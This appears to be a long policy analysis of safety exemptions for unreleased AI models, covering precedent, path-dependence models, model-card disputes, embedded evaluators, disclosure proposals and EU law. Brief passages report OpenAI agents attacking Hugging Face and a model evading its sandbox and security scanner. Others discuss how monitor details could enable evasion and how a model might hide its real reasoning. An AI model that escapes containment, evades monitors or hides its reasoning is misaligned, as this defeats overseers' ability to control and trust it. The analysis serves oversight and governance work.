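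A direct test would give two teams copies of the same base model. One team would build a safeguard into training from the start, and the other would add it at the end. Both would keep working until their models reached the same score on tests neither team had seen, including tests of agents using tools. Researchers would then compare the computing, staff time, delay and loss of ability involved in each approach. If adding the safeguard late was worse on these measures, and the gap grew with model size, the critics would have good evidence. If the results were similar, a company could reasonably leave many safeguards until it knew which prototypes it wanted to keep.

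Companies already hold some of the relevant records. If GPT-6.2 Astra shares a base with GPT-6.1, OpenAI knows how much work it took to turn a model it would not release into one that it would. For a model that reasons in vectors, it would be useful to measure how much work it takes to teach the model to write out its reasoning again, and to check that the text matches what the model actually computed. The check is needed because a model could learn to produce a plausible explanation with little training while its real reasoning stayed in the vectors.

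## How exceptions for prototypes become general practice

An exemption for a prototype can spread even when nobody reuses the prototype's weights, data or code. Competitors may notice that the company left out a safeguard and do the same. Someone may cite the exemption years later to defend another one, or the company's staff may get used to working without the safeguard.

### Copying and citing an exemption

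A developer may copy a competitor's exemption because keeping the safeguard would put it at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each take three weeks to write a safety report before releasing a model. If one starts publishing its reports after release, it reaches customers three weeks earlier, and the other loses sales until it does the same. A developer may also assume that a well-run competitor would not have dropped a safeguard that mattered, which is a poor inference if the competitor dropped it to save time.

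Under OpenAI's policy, a competitor's lower safety standard could lead OpenAI to lower its own, though with conditions. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version would let the company consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

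An exemption can spread further when people cite it than when they copy it, because someone who cites it may leave out the conditions. Suppose a company decides not to monitor a small prototype that runs on a disconnected computer. Two years later, an engineer wants to skip monitoring for Larch, the invented frontier model from earlier sections, and says the company has never monitored research models. This is true, but the reason for the original decision doesn't apply to Larch.

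### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can come to accept a danger without anyone deciding to lower its standards. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

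The designers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the rings still had enough margin, and let the flights continue. More damage followed on later flights, but each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and engineers came to expect some damage. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would make the rings less reliable. Their managers overruled them, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

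Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than recklessly breaking the rules, and that each decision had looked reasonable next to the one before it.

A safe record can mislead. Suppose a company stops checking the isolation of its prototypes, and each prototype then has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. The chance that 20 in a row cause none is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. After those 20, the staff may feel sure that the checks were unnecessary, but they would need about 300 prototypes without an incident to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1%. Even that conclusion assumes that the prototypes are alike, and a much more capable one could make the old record irrelevant.

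Experience sometimes justifies relaxing a rule, as when the FAA used 20 years of safety data to loosen its rules for some aircraft. It helps to decide in advance what would bring the rule back. For example, a company might skip a check on small prototypes until one makes an unauthorised connection, and write that condition down before any project depends on ignoring it.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident only partly fits Vaughan's account. NASA's engineers knew about the damaged O-rings, analysed them and formally accepted the risk. OpenAI's staff seem not to have understood the early warnings, which is a failure of communication. The incident would be a clearer case of normalization if staff had discussed the agents' internet access and decided it was acceptable because nothing bad had happened yet.

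### Arthur's model of path dependence

Vaughan studied one organisation. The usual starting point for studying how a practice spreads among many organisations is a 1989 paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In Arthur's model, people choose one after another between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half the other, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because there are more spare parts and trained mechanics.

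Arthur's model can be applied to safety practices by treating exempting prototypes and taking full measures as the two competing technologies. Suppose cautious developers value full measures 3 units more than an exemption, but each earlier adopter of a practice adds 1 unit to its value. Once exemptions lead by more than three adopters, even cautious developers choose them, so the lead can only grow. Arthur calls this lock-in. In his model, one technology or the other eventually locks in, but chance determines which, and it may be the worse of the two. If popularity added no value, each practice's share would settle at the proportion of developers who prefer it, regardless of the order in which they arrived.

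This outcome is called path dependence because it depends on the order of earlier events. Exemptions might well become more attractive as they spread, because a company that omits a safety report attracts less criticism if its competitors omit theirs too.

An even simpler model uses an urn that starts with one ball marked "exempt" and one marked "full measures". Each new developer draws a ball at random, copies the practice on it, and returns it with another ball of the same kind. If the first three developers all draw "exempt", the urn then holds four "exempt" balls and one "full measures" ball, so the fourth developer has an 80% chance of drawing "exempt".

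| Developers so far | Exempt | Full measures | Chance that the next developer chooses exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

The probability of this run is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. If the developers had tossed coins instead of copying, it would have been 1/8.

After the run, the expected long-run share of exempt choices is 4/5. To see why, suppose e of the n balls in the urn are exempt. The next ball is exempt with probability e/n, so the urn will on average contain e + e/n exempt balls out of n + 1. That is a share of

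(e + e/n) / (n + 1) = e/n

which is exactly the share before the draw. The expected share therefore stays at 4/5 however many developers follow. The actual share in any one history could settle elsewhere, but it has a 15 in 16 chance of ending up above one half.

Early choices matter much more than late ones in this model. If the urn already held 50 balls of each kind, three exempt choices in a row would raise the exempt share only from 50% to about 51.5%. The model also treats both choices the same way, so three developers in a row are just as likely to choose full measures, and they would influence later developers just as much.

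### Objections to the model

The urn model leaves out almost everything a developer would think about. Developers have reasons for their choices and can change their minds, whereas a ball never leaves the urn. Some companies have far more influence than others, and laws and accidents can make everybody reconsider at once.

The early exemptions lose their influence over time if some developers judge independently. Suppose that after the three exempt choices, half of all new developers ignore precedent, look at the evidence and choose full measures, while the rest copy at random as before. The expected exempt share then falls from 80% to 40% after 16 more developers, and in the long run it falls towards zero. If only one developer in ten judges independently, the share still falls towards zero, but it takes more than 5,000 further developers to reach 40%. Far fewer companies than that build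 frontier models, so an early exemption could influence practice for as long as it matters, even if the effect would eventually wear off.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a broader objection to stories of lock-in. A favourite example of lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived because of its early lead even though August Dvorak's layout was much faster. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. The best-known trial, by the US Navy, had serious flaws, and Dvorak himself had apparently been involved in it. A more careful test for the US government in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

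In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often influence later ones, but point out that this may do no harm. People may also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. To show a real failure, one has to show that people knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching, and still did not switch. Liebowitz and Margolis expected such cases to be rare, since someone can usually profit by correcting the mistake.

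By this standard, critics can't establish a harmful precedent just by finding an early exemption and a later one that resembles it. They also have to show that the later developer would otherwise have used the safeguard, and that the safeguard was worth its cost. But the argument from profit is weaker for safety than for keyboards. A typist who switches to a better layout gets the benefit, while much of the benefit of isolating a prototype goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who do not pay the developer for it. A bad exemption could therefore last longer than a bad keyboard layout.

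### Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label

Within months of Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, critics called it a dangerous precedent, and enough time has passed to check whether it was one. Google made the model public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental" and without a model card. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes the promises this seemed to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

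Google gave a different reason for the missing card. TIME reports that Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card because it was an experimental release. She said such releases were meant to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. At the model's production launch, Google would publish a card about the tests it had already run. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

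| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a card |
| 3 April | Google explains that the card is missing because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short card for the "preview" version |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document on specific evaluations |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | UK lawmakers publish their letter |

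The campaign group PauseAI says in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the "preview" model of 16 April was essentially the same as the "experimental" one. The document of 28 April concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

Sixty UK lawmakers had signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, when it appeared, and its page now lists 63. They argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its label. They asked why others would take safety standards seriously if a company that had helped to set them treated them as optional. They wanted Google to define deployment by public access, commit to a timetable for its reports, and name the testers of each model. The letter slightly overstated the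 delay in publishing the first model card, which came 22 days after release rather than a month.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It added, in a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that the institute received the model only after its public release. It also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

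If Google had finished its own tests before 25 March, as it maintained, the label delayed only the model card, not the testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote on X that the thin first card suggested unfinished testing, though Kahn and Nolan report that he also allowed that Google might have a new policy of withholding results until full release. The lawmakers have the better argument about publication, because the White House promise applied to public releases and the wording that Nolan and Kahn quote makes no exception for experimental ones.

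Gemini 2.5 Pro was public, so none of the reasoning about a few known users applied to it. Google used a label to extend an exemption that might suit a research prototype to what was effectively a product. The dispute therefore does not show that Google used weaker safeguards on an unreleased prototype.

### Whether later releases followed

Google had probably used this exemption before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its list of such reports, includes none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and according to a footnote, Google released that model only as an experimental one. The missing card for this less prominent model seems to have caused less controversy, and Google then treated its best model the same way. This is roughly the pattern Vaughan would predict, though Google has not published its reasons for either decision.

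Other developers also published late or thin safety reports in 2025, or none, but it is hard to show that they were copying Google. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February, before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and took 22 days to publish a safety report. In April it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", a different label from Google's with a similar effect. Meta published a short card for Llama 4, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. None of these companies is known to have cited Google's example. Sandra Wachter, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown, and that pressure could have led each company independently to delay, shorten or skip its reports.

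Google's later releases are evidence that the label did not set a lasting precedent. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" on 18 November 2025, and its list of model cards gives the same date for that model's card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a tool-using model also launched as a preview, was released on 7 October 2025, and its card has the same date. The list dates each card by its latest version, so both cards existed by the day of release. The list doesn't show whether the same is true of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced with restricted access on 30 September 2026. Its current card is dated 13 October, but there may have been an earlier version.

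OpenAI's practice also improved. According to TIME, GPT-5 and other launches in mid-2025 came with same-day reports. On this evidence, the labels "experimental" and "preview" did not become a general excuse for omitting a card.

Reports can also become less detailed without disappearing. Google told Kahn and Nolan in 2025 that it would publish its fuller safety reports once per model family, and Bankston objected that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August 2026, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for its acceptable uses and for more on its limitations. That is sensible if little has changed in three weeks. But after many such releases, a reader might depend on a description of a model several versions old, even though no single release looked like a breach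 of the commitments.

It isn't clear why the exemption failed to spread. Google had already published longer documents before the lawmakers wrote their letter, so the letter didn't prompt those. Earlier press criticism may have helped, and new laws may have had more effect than either the criticism or the letter. Publishing a card also takes little work for a company that has already done the tests, so this precedent was unusually easy to reverse. The critics could complain only because they could see a model on a public website and look for its card. Outsiders can't notice when a company drops a check on a model that only its employees use.

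### The spread of embedded evaluators

Cautious practices can also spread. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example that other developers could follow. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer let a permanent team of outside evaluators check its unreleased models, with access similar to an employee's. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, these "embedded" evaluators would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

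Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Amodei is also describing his own company's success, and the other companies might describe it differently.

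On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The agreements are progress in overseeing unreleased models because they cover models in training and in internal use, but they fall well short of the original proposal.

| September proposal | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|
| Permanent access | Short pilots, including six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
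| Access like an employee's | Selected models and records, limits on conversations with staff, no access to internal Slack |
| Checks on whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Not among the four evaluators' tasks |
| Reports on incidents | METR asked to analyse internal incidents, but its agreed task is to study one large training run |

Most of these details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes the work but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

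Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects on practical grounds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Conversations with employees help evaluators find problems they would not have thought to look for, so limiting those conversations does more harm than it might seem to. Tomek Korbak, a lead researcher on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' written reasoning, was OpenAI's contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company dismissed him. He believes OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

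It is uncertain how much of this spread was imitation, because OpenAI might have invited evaluators in even if Anthropic had done nothing. Altman made his promise in direct response to Amodei, but OpenAI was also under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. ITPro reports that OpenAI's November announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

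In the urn model, each developer makes an exact copy, but OpenAI's copy was weaker than the promise. If other developers copy OpenAI's version, "embedded evaluators" could come to mean short pilots with a fixed scope. Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But Mowshowitz thinks neither company gives evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect.

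On 30 November, Amodei proposed that US law require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", as part of a wider plan. Some critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) consider that plan far too weak. A legal minimum could stop the practice of embedding evaluators from weakening as it spreads, but the law would have to define "employee-like access", because OpenAI's agreements show how much a company can leave out when nobody has defined it.

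## What developers publish about unreleased models

Embedded evaluators may learn a lot about an unreleased model, but their agreements limit what they can share. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. The developer can separately publish or withhold the results a model produces, the method behind it, its weights, and the evidence about its safety.

Suppose Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, proves a theorem. If the company publishes the proof, mathematicians can check it and build on it without using Larch, and a criminal gains almost nothing. Results in some other fields are riskier. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography. Publishing a result like that before anyone has fixed the weaknesses could directly help an attacker.

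The method includes the architecture, the training procedure and the prompts. Other researchers need these details to repeat the work and find out why it succeeded. A competitor, or a hostile group with enough computing power, could use them to build a similar model without safeguards.

The weights let researchers examine Larch's internal workings and retrain it, but they are just as useful to someone who wants to train away its refusals, and the company can't recall the copies.

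Safety evidence consists of test results, known faults and descriptions of safeguards. Outsiders can use it to judge whether the precautions suit the model, and other developers can look for the same faults in their own systems. Of the four kinds of information, safety evidence probably helps criminals least, though a detailed description of a monitor could show them how to evade the monitor.

### GPT-2's staged release

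In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million weights. It held back the full model, which was more than 12 times as large, because it was concerned about misuse. Some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review.

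OpenAI only later turned the decision into a policy of staged release. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

Four research institutions studied the full GPT-2 model before the public had access to it, which gave OpenAI some outside evidence when it decided whether to publish the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it acknowledged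 that it couldn't know about every threat.

OpenAI also published a program that detected about 95% of the text generated by the full model. OpenAI thought this rate was too low for the program to be used alone, and accepted that publishing the program would help some people evade detection.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five unnamed groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of its full size. By November, other developers had released larger models, so withholding the full GPT-2 no longer did much to limit access to such models. OpenAI still completed the staged release, partly to give other developers an example of the whole process. It concluded that coordination between developers was difficult but possible, and that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, would probably be a foundation of responsible publication.

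It is hard to tell whether delaying the full release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. The lack of known misuse could mean that the staged release worked, or that the model was too weak to help propagandists much.

The release set a precedent, at least for a while. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar approaches. Explicit adoption is better evidence of imitation than similarity alone. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its own text generator, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and another model. A developer could use that comparison to justify both releasing the small version and holding back a larger one.

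OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by model size and eventually published the full model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic now usually stage the release of their leading models by widening access to an interface, and they keep the weights private. Staged release also only limits who can use a model. That was enough for GPT-2, which could only write text. It would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself.

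### Partnership on AI's category for research releases

OpenAI also worked on publication practices with Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit group of companies, academics, and civil society and media organisations. In 2019 they held a dinner to discuss the subject, then began a project to develop questions for scientists to ask themselves before publishing.

Partnership on AI later wrote the voluntary *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A developer chooses one category for its model's capability and another for the type of release, and gets a list of "baseline" and "recommended" practices. The release types are open access, restricted access through an interface, closed development inside the company, and research release.

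PAI describes a research release as a restricted release that demonstrates a concept or technique. It suggests three signs, any one of which can be enough: the developer wants to show a research product such as a demonstration, any commercial use would need much more work, or the model is less capable and reliable than commercial ones. PAI intends the category for models of limited practical use, but a developer could try to use it for a powerful model by calling the model a demonstration. The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that such a label can affect whether a developer publishes a model card.

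For frontier models, PAI expects less of a research release than of a product with restricted access.

| Practice | Research release | Product with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast capabilities before development | Not listed | Baseline |
| Write a testing and safety plan before research begins | Not listed | Baseline |
| Apply comprehensive cybersecurity standards from the start | Not listed | Baseline |
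| Test safety internally | Baseline | Baseline |
| Give outside researchers access for tests | Baseline | Baseline |
| Arrange independent audits | Recommended | Baseline |
| Run a separate programme of deliberate attacks on the model | Only as part of other steps | Baseline |
| Publish test results, limitations and risks | Baseline | Baseline |

A research release should also have a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and the developer should monitor the model afterwards.

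Some of the omissions make sense for a model that can do little outside a demonstration, but the missing cybersecurity standard is harder to defend. PAI lists that standard as a baseline for research releases of less capable "advanced" models, but not for more powerful frontier models. This may be an editing mistake, and the frontier list still includes tests for security weaknesses.

The list for frontier models in closed development includes internal tests, attacks on the model and a written safety plan, but omits publishing test results and monitoring a model in use. If Larch's developer followed only the baseline practices, its employees could use Larch every day without the public learning anything about the test results.

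The guidance is also fairly old. Partnership on AI (2023) released it for comment on 24 October 2023 and planned an update for 2024. The newest post on its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page dates from 26 November 2024. The online version of the guidance still gives Bard, the former name of Google's Gemini chatbot, as an example of a current model. Partnership on AI therefore seems not to have revised the guidance in response to the agents and internal deployments of 2026.

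### Mathematical results from hidden models

Companies had announced results from unreleased models well before 2026. In July 2025, OpenAI claimed that one had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The company didn't explain how the model differed from its predecessors or how much each solution cost, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved three of the contest's problems in 2024, but the company took more than a year to publish the methods behind it, according to Scientific American.

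In May 2026, OpenAI published its long-running unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture. It published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that summer. Willison noticed that the company gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each of the ten results but not the number of failed attempts. Ten successes in 20 attempts would be far more impressive than ten in 2,000.

The model behind the next release began training on 28 August 2026, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. In September OpenAI said it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not identify them all. By then, 27 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to companies using open problems to measure their models.

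OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists could not use. After receiving more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, it also made recommendations for companies that continued. These included publishing results promptly and disclosing the model, prompts and computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

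OpenAI followed part of this advice. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which it gave the model about 4,000 problems. It included estimates of the computing used, computer-checkable versions of many proofs, and shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten families. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name.

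The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Repeating the work would therefore require little besides the prompts and the model, neither of which OpenAI has released.

OpenAI was more open about its failures this time. It published about nine families of results for every 100 problems it tried, so readers could see roughly how selective the collection was. The ratio isn't quite a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out results it considered insignificant.

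Mathematicians could also check the proofs without the model. By 7 October, OpenAI had removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had computer-checkable versions. Publishing results without the model works fairly well in mathematics because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it.

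It still leaves other researchers at a disadvantage. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* also describes AGMAI's concern about a two-tier system in which companies with private models advance faster than everyone else. OpenAI could reduce this inequality by publishing the model's weights, but then anyone could use a very capable model for purposes other than mathematics. Giving mathematicians supervised access would reduce the inequality with less risk.

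### Results without a safety report

News reports on the manuscripts do not mention a system card, tests for dangerous capabilities or an account of how OpenAI contained the model. OpenAI may have published some of this elsewhere. It said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

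OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a reason to want that information. The company announced the result in May, and on 20 July it disclosed that the same model had evaded its sandbox and a security scanner. These failures may have happened after the announcement, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily hiding them in May. But for about two months, outsiders knew about the model's mathematical ability without knowing about this behaviour.

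The promise that OpenAI and other companies made at the White House in 2023 covers reports only on significant public releases, so it does not apply to unreleased models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) expects companies to have stronger reasons to break such promises as models improve. If writing a report delays a release, the delay costs more when the model would earn more. Reporting a dangerous capability may also damage the company's reputation. A model with no planned release has no sales to delay, but reporting its dangerous capabilities could still damage the company's reputation.

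Anthropic published much more about Claude Mythos Preview while the public still couldn't use it. Charnock and colleagues cite a system card reporting detailed benchmark results and a significant leap in hacking ability. They also cite a separate misalignment risk report from April 2026, in which Anthropic disclosed that it was using the model widely inside the company and had stress-tested it beforehand.

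Anthropic was preparing to give Mythos Preview to selected outside users, who would want to know its abilities and faults, whereas nobody outside OpenAI was using the mathematics model. Anthropic's system card therefore shows that a company can publish safety evidence without a public release, but it is weaker evidence that companies will do so for models used only internally.

Most of what Anthropic disclosed was also self-reported, but some outside checks exist. In May 2026, METR published a risk assessment for which four developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had let it use their strongest internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of internal-deployment risk to cover several companies.

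### What companies could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues proposed in 2026 that companies report regularly on the models they use for their own research and infrastructure. They prefer a separate report to a section in each system card. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, and the card may cover only the work that led to that model, so a company could use another model internally for years without describing it. They suggest a report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

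Their list has four categories, each with possible objections.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones, benchmark scores, share of computing | Competitors could learn the company's strategy | Publish summaries or wait a little, and give auditors the details |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human direction, share of changes to training systems that experts review | Competitors could learn private working methods | Describe the tasks in general terms |
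| Mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers could learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish an outline and send sensitive details through secure channels |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, responses to incidents | Weak procedures could embarrass the company | Let outsiders review the procedures confidentially |

The most serious objection is about security. If Larch's developer published the exact rules its monitor uses, a thief or a dishonest employee could plan around them. Larch's successor could do the same if the rules ended up in its training data. Charnock and colleagues reply that some information is much safer to publish. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well usually reveals no specific weakness, whereas details of a monitor might.

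Outsiders can also look for weaknesses without publishing them right away. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR compares responsible disclosure about AI to security research, where people who find software flaws need not announce them as soon as they find them. It wants companies to publish how they will decide whether to build more powerful models and how they will disclose dangerous capabilities, though it doesn't expect them to reveal everything about their models.

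Trade secrecy is harder to reconcile with public disclosure. Suppose Larch's developer reported that internal models now used 60% of the computing power it devotes to running AI, up from 20%. These percentages wouldn't reveal the total amount, but competitors might still infer that the company was automating its research and hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would let companies give such figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. The public would then lose one of the clearest signs of how fast AI research was becoming automated.

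A company may also avoid looking too closely if it has to publish whatever it finds, including embarrassing results. Confidential reviews reduce that temptation, but the public may not hear about the problems they uncover. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from deciding that a company's practices are inadequate, but they think finding weaknesses early is worth that risk.

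A company's report could also understate the risks of a model nobody else can examine, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They think companies have little incentive to mislead because a false report leaves a written record. This seems optimistic, since the record hurts the company only if somebody later discovers the truth. Much stronger protection for whistleblowers, which METR recommends, would help, as would more outside evaluations like METR's.

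Charnock and colleagues did not calculate how much staff time and money reporting would take. They expect companies to spend most of it at the start, listing their internal models and setting up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and from the confidential reports that some laws now require.

They would prioritise four questions for companies that find the full list too demanding. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond? How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models? What safeguards do the internal models have? What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

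OpenAI could have answered these questions in a few pages alongside the 722 manuscripts, without revealing the model's architecture, prompts or weights. Readers would have learned whether the mathematics model was also better than OpenAI's public models at hacking or biology, and whether anything was monitoring it.

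## How laws separate research from deployment

When OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, California's frontier AI law did not require it to publish a safety report on the model that wrote them. The law requires such a report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and OpenAI had released only the model's results. But the law also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks they find in models they use internally.

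A law can treat a model as undeployed for one purpose and regulate its use for another. Much depends on the event that triggers a legal duty. The EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress use different triggers or apply similar ones differently.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act begin when a company places a system or model on the EU market or puts a system into service. Article 3(11) counts supplying a system for the company's "own use" as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper think this definition can cover internal deployment. On that reading, the company behind Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, puts it into service when employees start using it for real work.

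Two exclusions protect research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model until it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) can apply for a system's whole life, but it covers only systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think Article 2(6) suits the deliberately faulty models that safety researchers build, but not a system that speeds up work on commercial models. Larch would also be unlikely to qualify because its developer built it for general purposes.

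The Act also distinguishes a model, such as Larch's weights, from a system, such as Larch with its interface, tools and permissions. Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to listed high-risk uses, which don't include writing code, so the duties on general-purpose models matter more here. Article 2(1)(a) applies those duties only when a company places a model on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service.

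Recital 97 may close this gap. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Employees can do little with bare weights, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most general-purpose models in internal use. But the recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

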